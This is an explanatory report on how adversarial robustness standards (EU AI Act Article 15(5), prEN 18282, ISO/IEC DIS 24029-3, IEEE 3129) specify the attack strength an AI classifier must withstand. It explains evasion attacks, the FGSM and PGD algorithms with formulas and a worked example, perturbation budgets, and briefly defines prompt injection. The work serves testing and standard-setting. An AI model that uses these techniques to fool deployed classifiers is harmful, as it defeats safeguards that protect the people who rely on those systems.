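# Setting the attack strength an AI system must withstand in adversarial robustness standards

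## What a required attack strength has to specify

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. A robustness standard has to specify the attack a system must withstand, much as a bridge's load rating specifies the weight it must carry. Attack strength has no single unit like the tonne, so the standard must state which changes to the input the attacker may make, how large those changes may be, what the attacker knows about the system, and how hard the attacker searches for a change that works. Otherwise, two developers can both report that their systems withstand adversarial attacks when they have tested against very different ones.

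### One adversarial example

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. In their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005, the classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees a pig.

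An algorithm computed the random-looking noise to push this kind of classifier towards a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found a hardly perceptible change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that spam filters already had the problem in 2004, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call this type of attack evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes only its input. Theorists are still studying the effect, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*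 (2026) starts from the same observation, that the two pictures can look identical to the human eye.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of how small changes to an input can change a classifier's answer. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n input values by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the total for the wrong label, and the weights have an average size of m, the total rises by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 0.005 and m = 0.01 (an invented figure), the total rises by about 7.5, which multiplies the odds of the wrong label by roughly 1,800 in a two-label classifier of this kind. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its shifts mostly cancel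 out.

### Threat model, attack family and perturbation budget

A robustness claim needs a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. An attacker with no limits can always succeed, for example by replacing a photograph of a pig with one of an airliner, and nobody would learn anything from the classifier's "mistake". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

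The attacker's goal determines what counts as a failure. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that untargeted attacks using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

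A standard first has to specify the attack family, meaning the kind of change the attacker may make. Examples include making small changes to every pixel, rotating or shifting an image, and rewording a chatbot prompt. Kurakin and colleagues compare their own attack, which may change every pixel slightly, with another team's use of printed glasses frames against face recognition, which can change a few pixels a lot. Most research also implicitly assumes that the attacker can edit pixel values directly. An attacker who has to work through a camera cannot, but Kurakin and colleagues found that a large fraction of their altered images still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone.

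Within a family the perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Measuring "largest" requires a distance, and two are common:

- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the square root.

If an attacker changes a two-value input by +0.03 and −0.04, the L∞ distance is 0.04 and the L2 distance is 0.05. The choice of distance hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal for a full image. Suppose one attacker changes all 150,528 values in an image by 0.01 and another changes a single value by 0.5. The single-value change is fifty times larger by L∞ (0.5 against 0.01) but nearly eight times smaller by L2 (0.5 against about 3.9). If a requirement covers "small changes only" without naming the distance, it is unclear whether it includes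 either attack.

The number also needs a scale. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) gives a budget of ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs whose colour values run from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with values from 0 to 1. On a common scale, the MNIST budget is about eight times larger.

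Every such budget rests on the assumption that a change of this size leaves the right answer the same, so the classifier should not change its output. This assumption is usually safe for images and small ε, but not in every domain. Carlini and colleagues give the counterexample of malware, where the attacker may rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage.

The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and parameters (the numbers set during training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as an attack by someone who knows the architecture but not the parameters. One argument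 for white-box tests, even though few real attackers have the parameters, is that a system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an uninformed one with the same budget, while the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which defenders assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak. A defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

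### Robustness as a worst case

Ordinary testing measures the average error rate on a sample of inputs, which is close to useless for attacks. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, the relevant measure is the worst result anywhere in the set of changes that the threat model permits.

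To write this down one needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For the pig at 91% the loss is about 0.09. Once "airliner" has 99%, at most 1% remains for "pig", and the loss is at least 4.6. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the quantity to control as

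$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. δ is the attacker's change to x, and S is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. With an L∞ budget of ε, S contains every δ that changes no single value in x by more than ε. The max takes the highest loss the attacker can cause on each input, and 𝔼 averages that loss over inputs. The attack family and budget enter the formula only through S, so changing S changes what ρ measures.

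### Two attacks on a two-value input

Attacking a model means trying to solve that inner maximisation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does it in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per input value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. So FGSM moves every input value up or down by the full ε, whichever raises the loss at the starting point.

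Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here t is the step number and α is the step size. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, using the current point xᵗ. Π is projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. With an L∞ budget, projection clips any value that is more than ε from the original back to a distance of exactly ε.

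Suppose the input is (0.50, 0.20), ε is 0.10 and α is 0.04, and that changing the two values by u and v raises the loss by 2u − 0.5v + 20uv. This function is invented. A real network's loss depends on thousands of values and has no such simple form. The gradient at the start is (2, −0.5), so both attacks begin by raising the first value and lowering the second.

| Attack | Gradient signs | Input afterwards | Rise in loss |
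|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, its only step | +, − | (0.60, 0.10) | 0.05 |
| PGD, step 1 | +, − | (0.54, 0.16) | 0.07 |
| PGD, step 2 | +, + | (0.58, 0.20) | 0.16 |
| PGD, step 3 | +, + | (0.62, 0.24), clipped to (0.60, 0.24) | 0.26 |
| PGD, step 4 | +, + | (0.64, 0.28), clipped to (0.60, 0.28) | 0.32 |
| PGD, step 5 | +, + | (0.64, 0.32), clipped to (0.60, 0.30) | 0.35 |

After one small step, the second gradient entry has changed sign, so PGD reverses direction on that coordinate. FGSM has already used its whole budget moving in the wrong direction, and it ends with a seventh of the damage. PGD's 0.35 happens to be the true maximum over the permitted set in this example. Both attacks had the same budget and differed only in search effort.

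The function was built to make FGSM perform badly. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for a linear model such as logistic regression, because the gradient signs never change. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes FGSM as PGD with one step and α = ε, so the two attacks lie on one scale of effort. Kurakin and colleagues, who used an early version of the iterated attack, moved each colour value by 1 out of 255 per step and tied the number of steps to the budget; for ε = 8 their rule gives 10 steps. They chose the number of steps partly to keep the computation manageable, a constraint that a patient attacker may not share.

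### Training against the worst case

The same formula yields a way to build a sturdier model. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the worst case as mild as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In practice, the developer takes a small batch of training examples, attacks each one using the current model, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the max is inside the min, the attacker moves second and can see all the parameters, so the formula represents white-box access. Goodfellow and colleagues had used an early form in which half the training loss was ordinary loss and half was loss on FGSM-altered inputs.

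Danskin's theorem allows the developer to solve the inner problem first, by finding the worst δ, and then compute the parameter update with δ fixed at that value. Strictly, the theorem applies only if that δ really is the worst one, and nobody can usually be sure of that on a neural network. The tutorial chapter reports that in practice, the better the attack solves the inner problem, the better the training works.

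If training did reduce the worst-case loss to nearly zero, no permitted change would fool the model on the inputs included in the average. That protection would not extend to changes outside S. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained against small L∞ changes to withstand a rotation, and according to the tutorial chapter, it would not be expected to withstand even an L2 attack.

### Upper and lower bounds

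For a given test set and threat model, a model's true robustness is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing this exactly takes far too long for any large network, so testers have to bound it from above and below.

Evaluators can bound a model's true robustness from above by attacking it. A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and see the wrong label, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful change. The share of inputs that survive, the *robust accuracy*, is therefore an upper bound. Evaluators can bound true robustness from below by proving, for a given input, that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. If the proof fails, the input may still be safe. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes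 a proof method that catches every adversarial example within the budget but may also flag some harmless inputs, because it checks a region somewhat larger than the attacker can reach. The share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with such a proof, the *certified accuracy*, is a lower bound.

An image classifier might label 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly when nobody interferes. If an attack breaks 250 of those, 700 remain correct and robust accuracy is 70%. If a proof method certifies 550, certified accuracy is 55%. True robust accuracy then lies between 55% and 70%, with 150 pictures undecided. If a better attack breaks 60 of the 150 and a tighter proof certifies 30 others, the range narrows to between 58% and 64%, though the model has not changed. With a pass mark of 60%, the model passes on the attack result and fails on the proof, even though both results are correct.

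Newcomers can find the literature confusing because many papers measure damage instead of robustness, which swaps upper and lower bounds. Uesato and colleagues, for example, use adversarial risk, the average worst-case loss. An attack gives a *lower* bound on this risk, which is equivalent to an upper bound on robustness. They call the difference between the true risk and the risk measured with a particular attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and it can be very large. For PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, they list an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 75% under the original style of evaluation and less than 10% under a stronger attack with the same budget of 8 out of 255. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues scored 47% in the original evaluation and almost the same under the stronger attack, so a buyer who relied on the original figures would have chosen the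 less robust model.

Carlini and colleagues stress that proofs of robustness are limited too, because each one holds only for the specific inputs that somebody checked. Even a certified accuracy of 100% on a test set guarantees nothing about the next picture a customer sends in.

### Two meanings of "certified"

In the research literature, "certified" refers to a mathematical guarantee, as when Vassilev and colleagues list "certified techniques" among the promising defences. In commerce and regulation, a certified product is one that some body has examined against a standard and passed. A system can be certified in one sense and not the other. An inspector could award a certificate to a classifier that survived a list of attacks but has a certified accuracy of zero because nobody attempted a proof, while a research model with excellent certified accuracy could have no certificate. The simplest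 remedy is to keep "certified" for the mathematical guarantee and to call the check against a standard a conformity assessment.

### The five choices

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) splits capability in adversarial robustness into knowledge, constraints such as a perturbation budget, and computational effort. For a requirement, it helps to split the constraints further into kind and size, and to add the result that counts as a pass, which makes five choices in all. A complete requirement for an image classifier might be that, on 1,000 test pictures, the system must still classify at least 60% correctly when an attacker with full access to the model changes any colour value by at most 8 out of 255, using 100 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starting points.

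1. **Permitted changes.** Here, changes to individual colour values. Rotations, stickers and everything else are outside the requirement.
2. **Size.** At most 8 out of 255 in L∞ distance, with the distance and the scale both stated.
3. **Attacker knowledge.** Full access, so white-box.
4. **Search effort.** 100 steps, 10 starts. For a black-box attacker the natural unit is queries. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) gives the name "strength" to the number of queries alone, which is a much narrower use of the word than attack strength as a whole.
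5. **Acceptance threshold.** At least 60% correct. Mathematics cannot supply this number. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk, on the grounds that it depends too heavily on the application.

If a requirement omits any one of these, a developer can pass by choosing an easy setting for it. For example, a requirement that fixes the budget at 8/255 but omits the effort permits a test with FGSM alone.

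These choices also limit which attacks a tester can count as breaking the system. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds that limit has not broken it, even if the attack stays within a small L∞ budget and the finding may be useful. By the same rule, a tester who fools the classifier above by tilting the picture has found a real weakness, but the system still meets the requirement.

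## What current standards require and who sets the number

The sample requirement for an image classifier gave a value for each of the five choices. None of the main standards and drafts does this in its freely available text. Most let the developer choose the values, alone or with a tester, and mainly require that someone record them.

### From Article 15(5) to a European standard

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Their defences must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality,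 and flaws in the model.

This settles only part of one of the five choices. A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name) learns that adversarial examples count. The word "appropriate" is its only guide to which changes to the input it must consider, how large they may be, what the attacker knows, how long the attacker searches and how many failures are acceptable.

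These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

EU product law usually relies on harmonised standards to turn words like "appropriate" into testable requirements. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose committees write the standard. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the company meets the corresponding article of the law unless someone shows otherwise. Following the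 standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show in another way that it meets the law.

The first standard to complete this route for the AI Act covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission cited EN 18286 in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, so a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The standard intended for Article 15(5) is still a draft, so providers cannot yet get a presumption for their systems' resistance to attack.

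That draft is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a set of cybersecurity specifications better known as prEN 18282. A joint committee of the two bodies wrote it in response to the Commission's standardisation request, and their catalogue entry lists two request numbers, M/593 and M/613. The scope clause repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word and states that the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal.

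A perturbation budget with a pass mark would be an objective criterion of that kind. The public sample does not show whether the draft contains one, because it ends partway through the definitions in clause 3 and omits the text of clause 11, on testing. The full draft costs at least €149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it. The contents list includes clause 11.5 on adversarial testing, with headings for identifying relevant attacks, test design and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and clause 11.9, headed "Acceptance criteria". Clause 11.9 could set a fixed percentage or instruct the provider to choose one.

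The public pages do settle a few things. The introduction to CEN and CENELEC's draft sets out four principles for reading the rest, and two of them bear on attack strength:

- **Principle 3.** AI security techniques are not equally mature for every type of system. Where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.
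- **Principle 4.** Nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk. The draft offers no guarantee against all possible attacks and aims at proportionate mitigation in line with the state of the art.

Principle 3 would make any attack strength fixed in the draft a default that a provider could depart from by giving reasons. The principle covers "techniques, tools, and practices", which seems broad enough to include tests as well as defences. If clause 11 required 100 steps of PGD, for example, a provider whose system gives no usable gradients could argue that the technique is unattainable and run a weaker search.

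The definitions only loosely specify the kind and size of change. An adversarial example is an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition gives no distance measure or number, so one provider could take "small" to mean 2 out of 255 and another could take it to include a sticker on a road sign. Model evasion is defined more widely, as any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The draft also defines prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a user's input or in a document that the system later reads. A budget in L∞ or L2 distance is not a useful measure of a planted instruction, so a provider of a language system would need another way to express size.

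The draft also has no normative references, which are outside documents whose content counts as part of a standard's requirements. So no such reference requires a provider to test against an attack or meet a threshold from an ISO or ETSI document.

#### Where the European drafts stand

On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to their national members for comment and a vote, a stage called the enquiry. This was more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue, 27 August 2025. The German public enquiry closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN. The catalogue entry lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027 but no enquiry result.

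CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a national body that complained in June 2026 about a missing or weak attack strength would see no change in the first edition, the one providers will have when the duties begin to apply.

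Robustness has a separate project. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as Part 5, "Robustness", with the planned number EN 18229-5 and a start date of 4 August 2026. Part 5 has no text yet, and a different working group is responsible for it. The Act also separates the two subjects, covering errors, faults and inconsistencies in Article 15(4) and attackers in Article 15(5). It is not yet clear whether Part 5 will cover deliberate attacks or leave them to the cybersecurity standard.

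Part 5 may also be late. The cybersecurity project began on 5 November 2024, according to DIN, and its planned publication date is about 26 months later. If EN 18229-5 takes as long, it would appear in October 2028, after both of the Act's application dates.

### Thresholds that the developer sets

The international bodies ISO and IEC cover testing in more detail in a draft whose full text is public, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (DIS 24029-3, 2025). The draft is the third part of a series and covers statistical methods, which test a network on samples. Part 2 covers mathematical proofs.

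The draft's general rule is that the developer sets the requirements before measuring robustness. When planning the system, the developer specifies the perturbations it should withstand. The developer should formally describe their type, variability and intensity and justify that description, and must then set and justify thresholds. A later clause repeats that the threshold must be determined "ahead of the assessment", based on the task, domain, use case, existing knowledge and good practice.

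Fixing the threshold in advance stops a developer from choosing one that it already knows the system meets. But the planning clause lets a developer leave the threshold unset until design and development, when it must define one "considering a baseline performance evaluation". If the baseline shows that attacks of the chosen size fool the model on 42% of inputs, the developer may set the maximum failure rate at 45%, write a justification and pass the formal assessment some months later. The developer has set the threshold before the assessment, as the draft requires, but it already knew roughly what the result would be. It may also adjust the definition of the domain during development, which can change which inputs and perturbations count.

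ISO/IEC also allow different kinds of threshold, and the choice can determine whether a system passes. One method measures the drop in performance between normal and perturbed inputs, while another measures the share of tests that the system fails. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 62% to 55% under attack, and another's falls from 95% to 80%. If the maximum drop is 10 percentage points, the first model passes and the second fails, although the second is far more accurate under attack. If the maximum failure rate is 30%, the first model fails and the second passes.

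The two-sentence clause on adversarial robustness defines the measure as the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". This requires a perturbation budget, but the clause gives neither its value nor the distance metric. It lists FGSM and PGD as methods that "can be used" to create the perturbation. It also lists an interpretability technique, which is rather odd because that technique is for analysing what happens inside the network. The clause sets no minimum number of steps or starting points and does not rank the methods.

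That list is a serious weakness because FGSM can miss most of the damage that PGD finds with the same budget, as in the worked example above. Two developers could test the same network with the same budget and maximum failure rate, and one could pass while the other fails because they picked different methods from the list. A reviewer could still object to a test that uses only FGSM, since the draft ties thresholds to "applicable good practices" and few specialists would accept such a test. But the clause lists the methods as alternatives, so the reviewer would have to base the objection on something outside the clause.

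ISO/IEC warn developers against overinterpreting the results of some methods. One of these methods estimates the smallest perturbation that would change the network's answer. The draft recommends using this estimate to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness, even though it seems to be the figure a standard needs.

The vote on this text closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's project entry for the ISO/IEC draft. ISO/IEC have since registered a final draft for formal approval. The committee may have changed the clause on FGSM and PGD in that draft, which is not public, so anyone relying on the clause will need to check the published standard.

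### Values that the tester and requester agree

IEEE 3129-2023, an active standard from the engineering association IEEE (2023), sets out a procedure for testing image recognition services that customers reach over the internet. The tests cover ordinary image corruptions, such as fog and blur, and adversarial attacks. Under the standard, the requester of a test may be a customer or the service's provider, and the tester may be a customer, the provider or an independent laboratory.

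Before testing starts, the tester and the requester must agree on which attacks to run and determine the attack parameters, such as the Lp bound. Lp is a family of distances that includes L2 and L∞, and the bound is what this report calls the perturbation budget. In IEEE's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the test case, the parties *should* fix the Lp bound before the test and *shall* set a maximum number of queries. The planning clause is stricter about parameters in general, so the safest reading is that the parties must fix both in advance. The standard does not give a value for either one.

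Of the choices that define attack strength, the IEEE standard comes closest to settling how much the attacker knows. It specifies a black-box test, in which the tester uses the service's public interface and has no access to the model's parameters. The tester can build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the service, or send the service queries and learn from the answers. Query attacks are harder when the service returns only labels, because labels give the attacker much less information than probabilities. According to its introduction, providers also need white-box tests during development, but the standard does not cover them. A good result therefore gives little indication of how the model would hold up if its parameters leaked.

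An annex lists 12 substitute-model attacks and 16 query attacks that testers "should" try. The annex is informative, not binding, so the parties choose which attacks to use. They would follow the standard if they agreed on FGSM and one easy query attack, with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and a limit of 50 queries, or on all 28 attacks, with a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

What counts as a correct answer is also partly negotiable. When a service returns several labels with confidences, the parties may count the answer as correct if the right label has the highest confidence, or if it is anywhere among the top few. Under a top-five rule, the attacker has to push the right label out of the top five, which is much harder than displacing it from first place. The provider can therefore get a better score with the same model and attacks.

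IEEE 3129 requires detailed reporting. The report must list each attack and its settings, the source of the images, the metrics and the results, and the tester must give the requester whatever they need to repeat the evaluation. A reader can then see that the attack budget was 1 out of 255. The standard has scoring formulas but no pass mark, so the reader must also decide whether the score is good enough.

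IEEE's companion standard for language services, 3168-2024, covers attacks that alter characters, words or sentences. A limit on these changes can't be expressed in pixel values.

### ETSI and NIST

ETSI, a third European standards body, has two relevant documents. TR 104 066 describes ways to test the security of AI, but it is a technical report, which gives information and imposes no requirements. EN 304 223 is a full standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. As part of a security assessment, developers must test what they release, and the standard recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. However, it contains no perturbation budget, query limit or acceptable failure rate.

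NIST published a taxonomy, AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues. A standards committee could use its terms to write a precise requirement, but would have to get the values for attack strength from another source.

The table sets the main documents against the five choices.

| Document | Permitted changes | Size | Attacker knowledge | Search effort | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
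| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| prEN 18282 (CEN and CENELEC), free pages only | "Small" perturbations, evasion, prompt injection | No value | Text not free | Text not free | Text not free |
| DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC) | Developer specifies | Fixed maximum, value open | Not stated | FGSM or PGD, no minimum | Developer sets and justifies |
| IEEE 3129 (IEEE) | Tester and requester agree | Tester and requester agree | Black-box | Query limit required, value agreed | None |

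### The case for leaving the value open

Committees have good reasons for not writing "8 out of 255" into a standard. The main reason is that a horizontal standard, one that applies across all sectors, has to cover systems as different as a scanner that reads X-rays, a camera at a border gate and a program that ranks job applications. An attacker at the border gate can wear printed glasses but can't edit pixels, while a job applicant can rewrite the whole application. No single ε makes sense for all of these systems, and for text there may be no sensible ε at all. The same failure rate can also do far more harm in a car than in a photo album.

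The argument is sound for the kind and size of the change and for the acceptance threshold, but much weaker for search effort. The number of PGD steps a tester should run has little to do with whether the picture shows a tumour or a passport. If the model has usable gradients and the threat model gives the attacker access to them, a longer search is almost always the better test, and it is practical for an ordinary image classifier. Committees could therefore require a minimum effort for each broad type of system without knowing anything about the sector. They would need separate rules for systems without gradients and for very large models, where a hundred steps from ten starting points can take a great deal of computation. IEEE's mandatory query limit shows that a general standard can at least require the parties to state the effort.

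Defenders of open values also point out that attacks improve faster than standards do. If a standard had specified the attack first used to test PixelDefend, that defence would have continued to pass after a stronger attack broke it. The Commission says European standards take six years on average to develop and has proposed reforms to cut this to four, according to *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*, a Romanian news report from Calea Europeană. IEEE reviews each standard at least once every ten years. The newest dated attack paper in the bibliography of IEEE 3129 is from 2021, so the list could be twelve years old by the latest permitted review.

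This is a good argument against requiring only one named attack, but a standard could still set a minimum. It could name a set of attacks that every tester must run and also require testers to try stronger ones published since the standard was written. Even an old minimum would catch a developer who tested with FGSM alone, which a clause that lets developers choose their own attacks does not. There is a real risk that developers would tune their systems to pass the named attacks and nobody would pay for further testing, but developers who choose their own attacks can tune to those just as easily.

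Another argument for leaving the values open is that a fixed number may be unattainable. If every provider of some kind of system fails the test, regulators have to ban the whole product category or ignore the standard. Principle 3 of prEN 18282 seems to address this problem by allowing a justified alternative when a technique is out of reach. That also weakens the case for having no number at all, because the committee can set a default if providers can already depart from it for good reason.

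### When the developer sets its own examination

The objection to this flexibility is that a developer who chooses the attack, the budget and the pass mark can hardly fail, and has a commercial interest in passing. Even an honest team that has spent a year training against changes of 4 out of 255 will naturally regard changes of that size as the realistic threat.

Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess conformity themselves, through a procedure called internal control, so no outside body has to review the test before the system goes on sale. If the harmonised standard also let the provider choose the attack strength, the same company could set the threshold, run the attack, judge the result and declare that its system conforms.

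Under the ISO/IEC draft, the developer must record why it picked its thresholds, and a market authority that investigates after an incident can read the file. A developer that expects this has some reason to choose defensible values. The strength of this incentive depends on whether the authority has staff who know that FGSM is a weak attack, and on how often anyone reads the file. Written reasons also don't help a customer compare two products, since one provider can argue well for a threshold of 2 out of 255, another can argue well for 8 out of 255, and both can call their products "robust".

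The arrangement in IEEE 3129 is a better reply, because the requester may be a customer. A bank buying a face recognition service can insist on a budget, a list of attacks and a query limit, and can hire its own laboratory. The bank bears much of the loss if the service fails, so it has an incentive to set adequate requirements. This works for buyers with expertise and bargaining power. It does little for a small firm that accepts a standard contract, and nothing for people whose faces the system misreads, since they are not party to the agreement. When the provider is both requester and tester, as the standard allows, no other party has to agree to the terms.

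If a standards committee chose the attack strength, individual developers would no longer choose it, but the industry might still do so. According to IEEE, twelve organisations were represented in the working group for IEEE 3129. Six were companies, including Alibaba, Microsoft and the Chinese face recognition company Cloudwalk, and six were universities and research institutes. Companies have a legitimate place there because they know what their systems can do and what tests cost. But if many members will later have their own systems tested, the committee may choose a strength that most of those systems can already withstand.

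Outsiders can only object to a number if they can see how the committee chose it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more open. According to Calea Europeană, the Commission's reform proposal would require standards bodies to secure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also create registers with free access to standards that support EU law, so anyone could read a finished standard's clause on acceptance criteria without paying.

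### One method, different numbers for each sector

One compromise would split the five choices between two levels. The horizontal standard would fix the method: how to write the threat model, which distances and scales to state, the minimum search effort for each type of system, and what the report must contain. Sector standards, or profiles attached to the horizontal standard, would fix the permitted changes, the budget and the acceptance threshold. A profile for border gates could specify printed glasses and a maximum failure rate, and a profile for X-ray software could specify small pixel changes by someone with access to the hospital's network.

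This answers the context argument without leaving the values to each developer, and it lets people who know the consequences of a failure set the numbers. A sector can also change its budget without reopening the general standard.

This split leaves some high-risk uses without an obvious technical committee to write a profile. Hiring software, for example, lacks the long tradition of safety standards that medical devices have, so its default would probably remain whatever the provider chooses. One vision model may also be used in products from several sectors, each with its own budget. The horizontal standard could make this easier to handle by requiring every developer to report results at the same series of budgets, say 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, so that each sector could find the result for the budget it uses.

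Timing is harder to solve, because sector committees can't sensibly write profiles before the horizontal method is stable, and the first high-risk duties apply from December 2027. The Commission has one quicker instrument, common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself when suitable standards are missing. Its reform proposal would clarify their use as a fallback. If the harmonised standards don't include a usable attack strength, the Commission could in principle use common specifications to set one, but its officials would face the same questions about context and the state of the art that the committees have so far left to others.

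## Choosing the permitted changes and their size

Three L∞ budgets are in wide use: 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A sector committee that copied one of them when setting the permitted changes and ε for its own profile would be using a number that researchers adopted for experiments. None of the three appears to come from a study of what a real attacker can do.

### Where the customary image budgets come from

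The first two are well established largely because of Mądry and colleagues, who trained their MNIST model against changes of up to 0.3 and their CIFAR-10 model against changes of up to 8 out of 255. On the same scale, the MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large.

MNIST tolerates such a large budget because its pixels are nearly all pure black (0) or pure white (1). With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so a simple threshold still separates them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that the MNIST model's first layer had learned thresholds at roughly 0.3 and 0.7. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker could turn every pixel the same grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017)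 reports that retraining the model at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, failed above 0.3. So 0.3 is close to the most that this training method can handle on MNIST, which makes it a good research problem, but it doesn't measure what people who forge the digits on cheques can do.

Researchers keep using 8/255 for CIFAR-10 so that their results are comparable. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, still used it seven years after Mądry and colleagues, and they measured their progress against RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. A team that tested at 6/255 because its customers' attackers couldn't make larger changes would be unable to compare its result with anyone else's.

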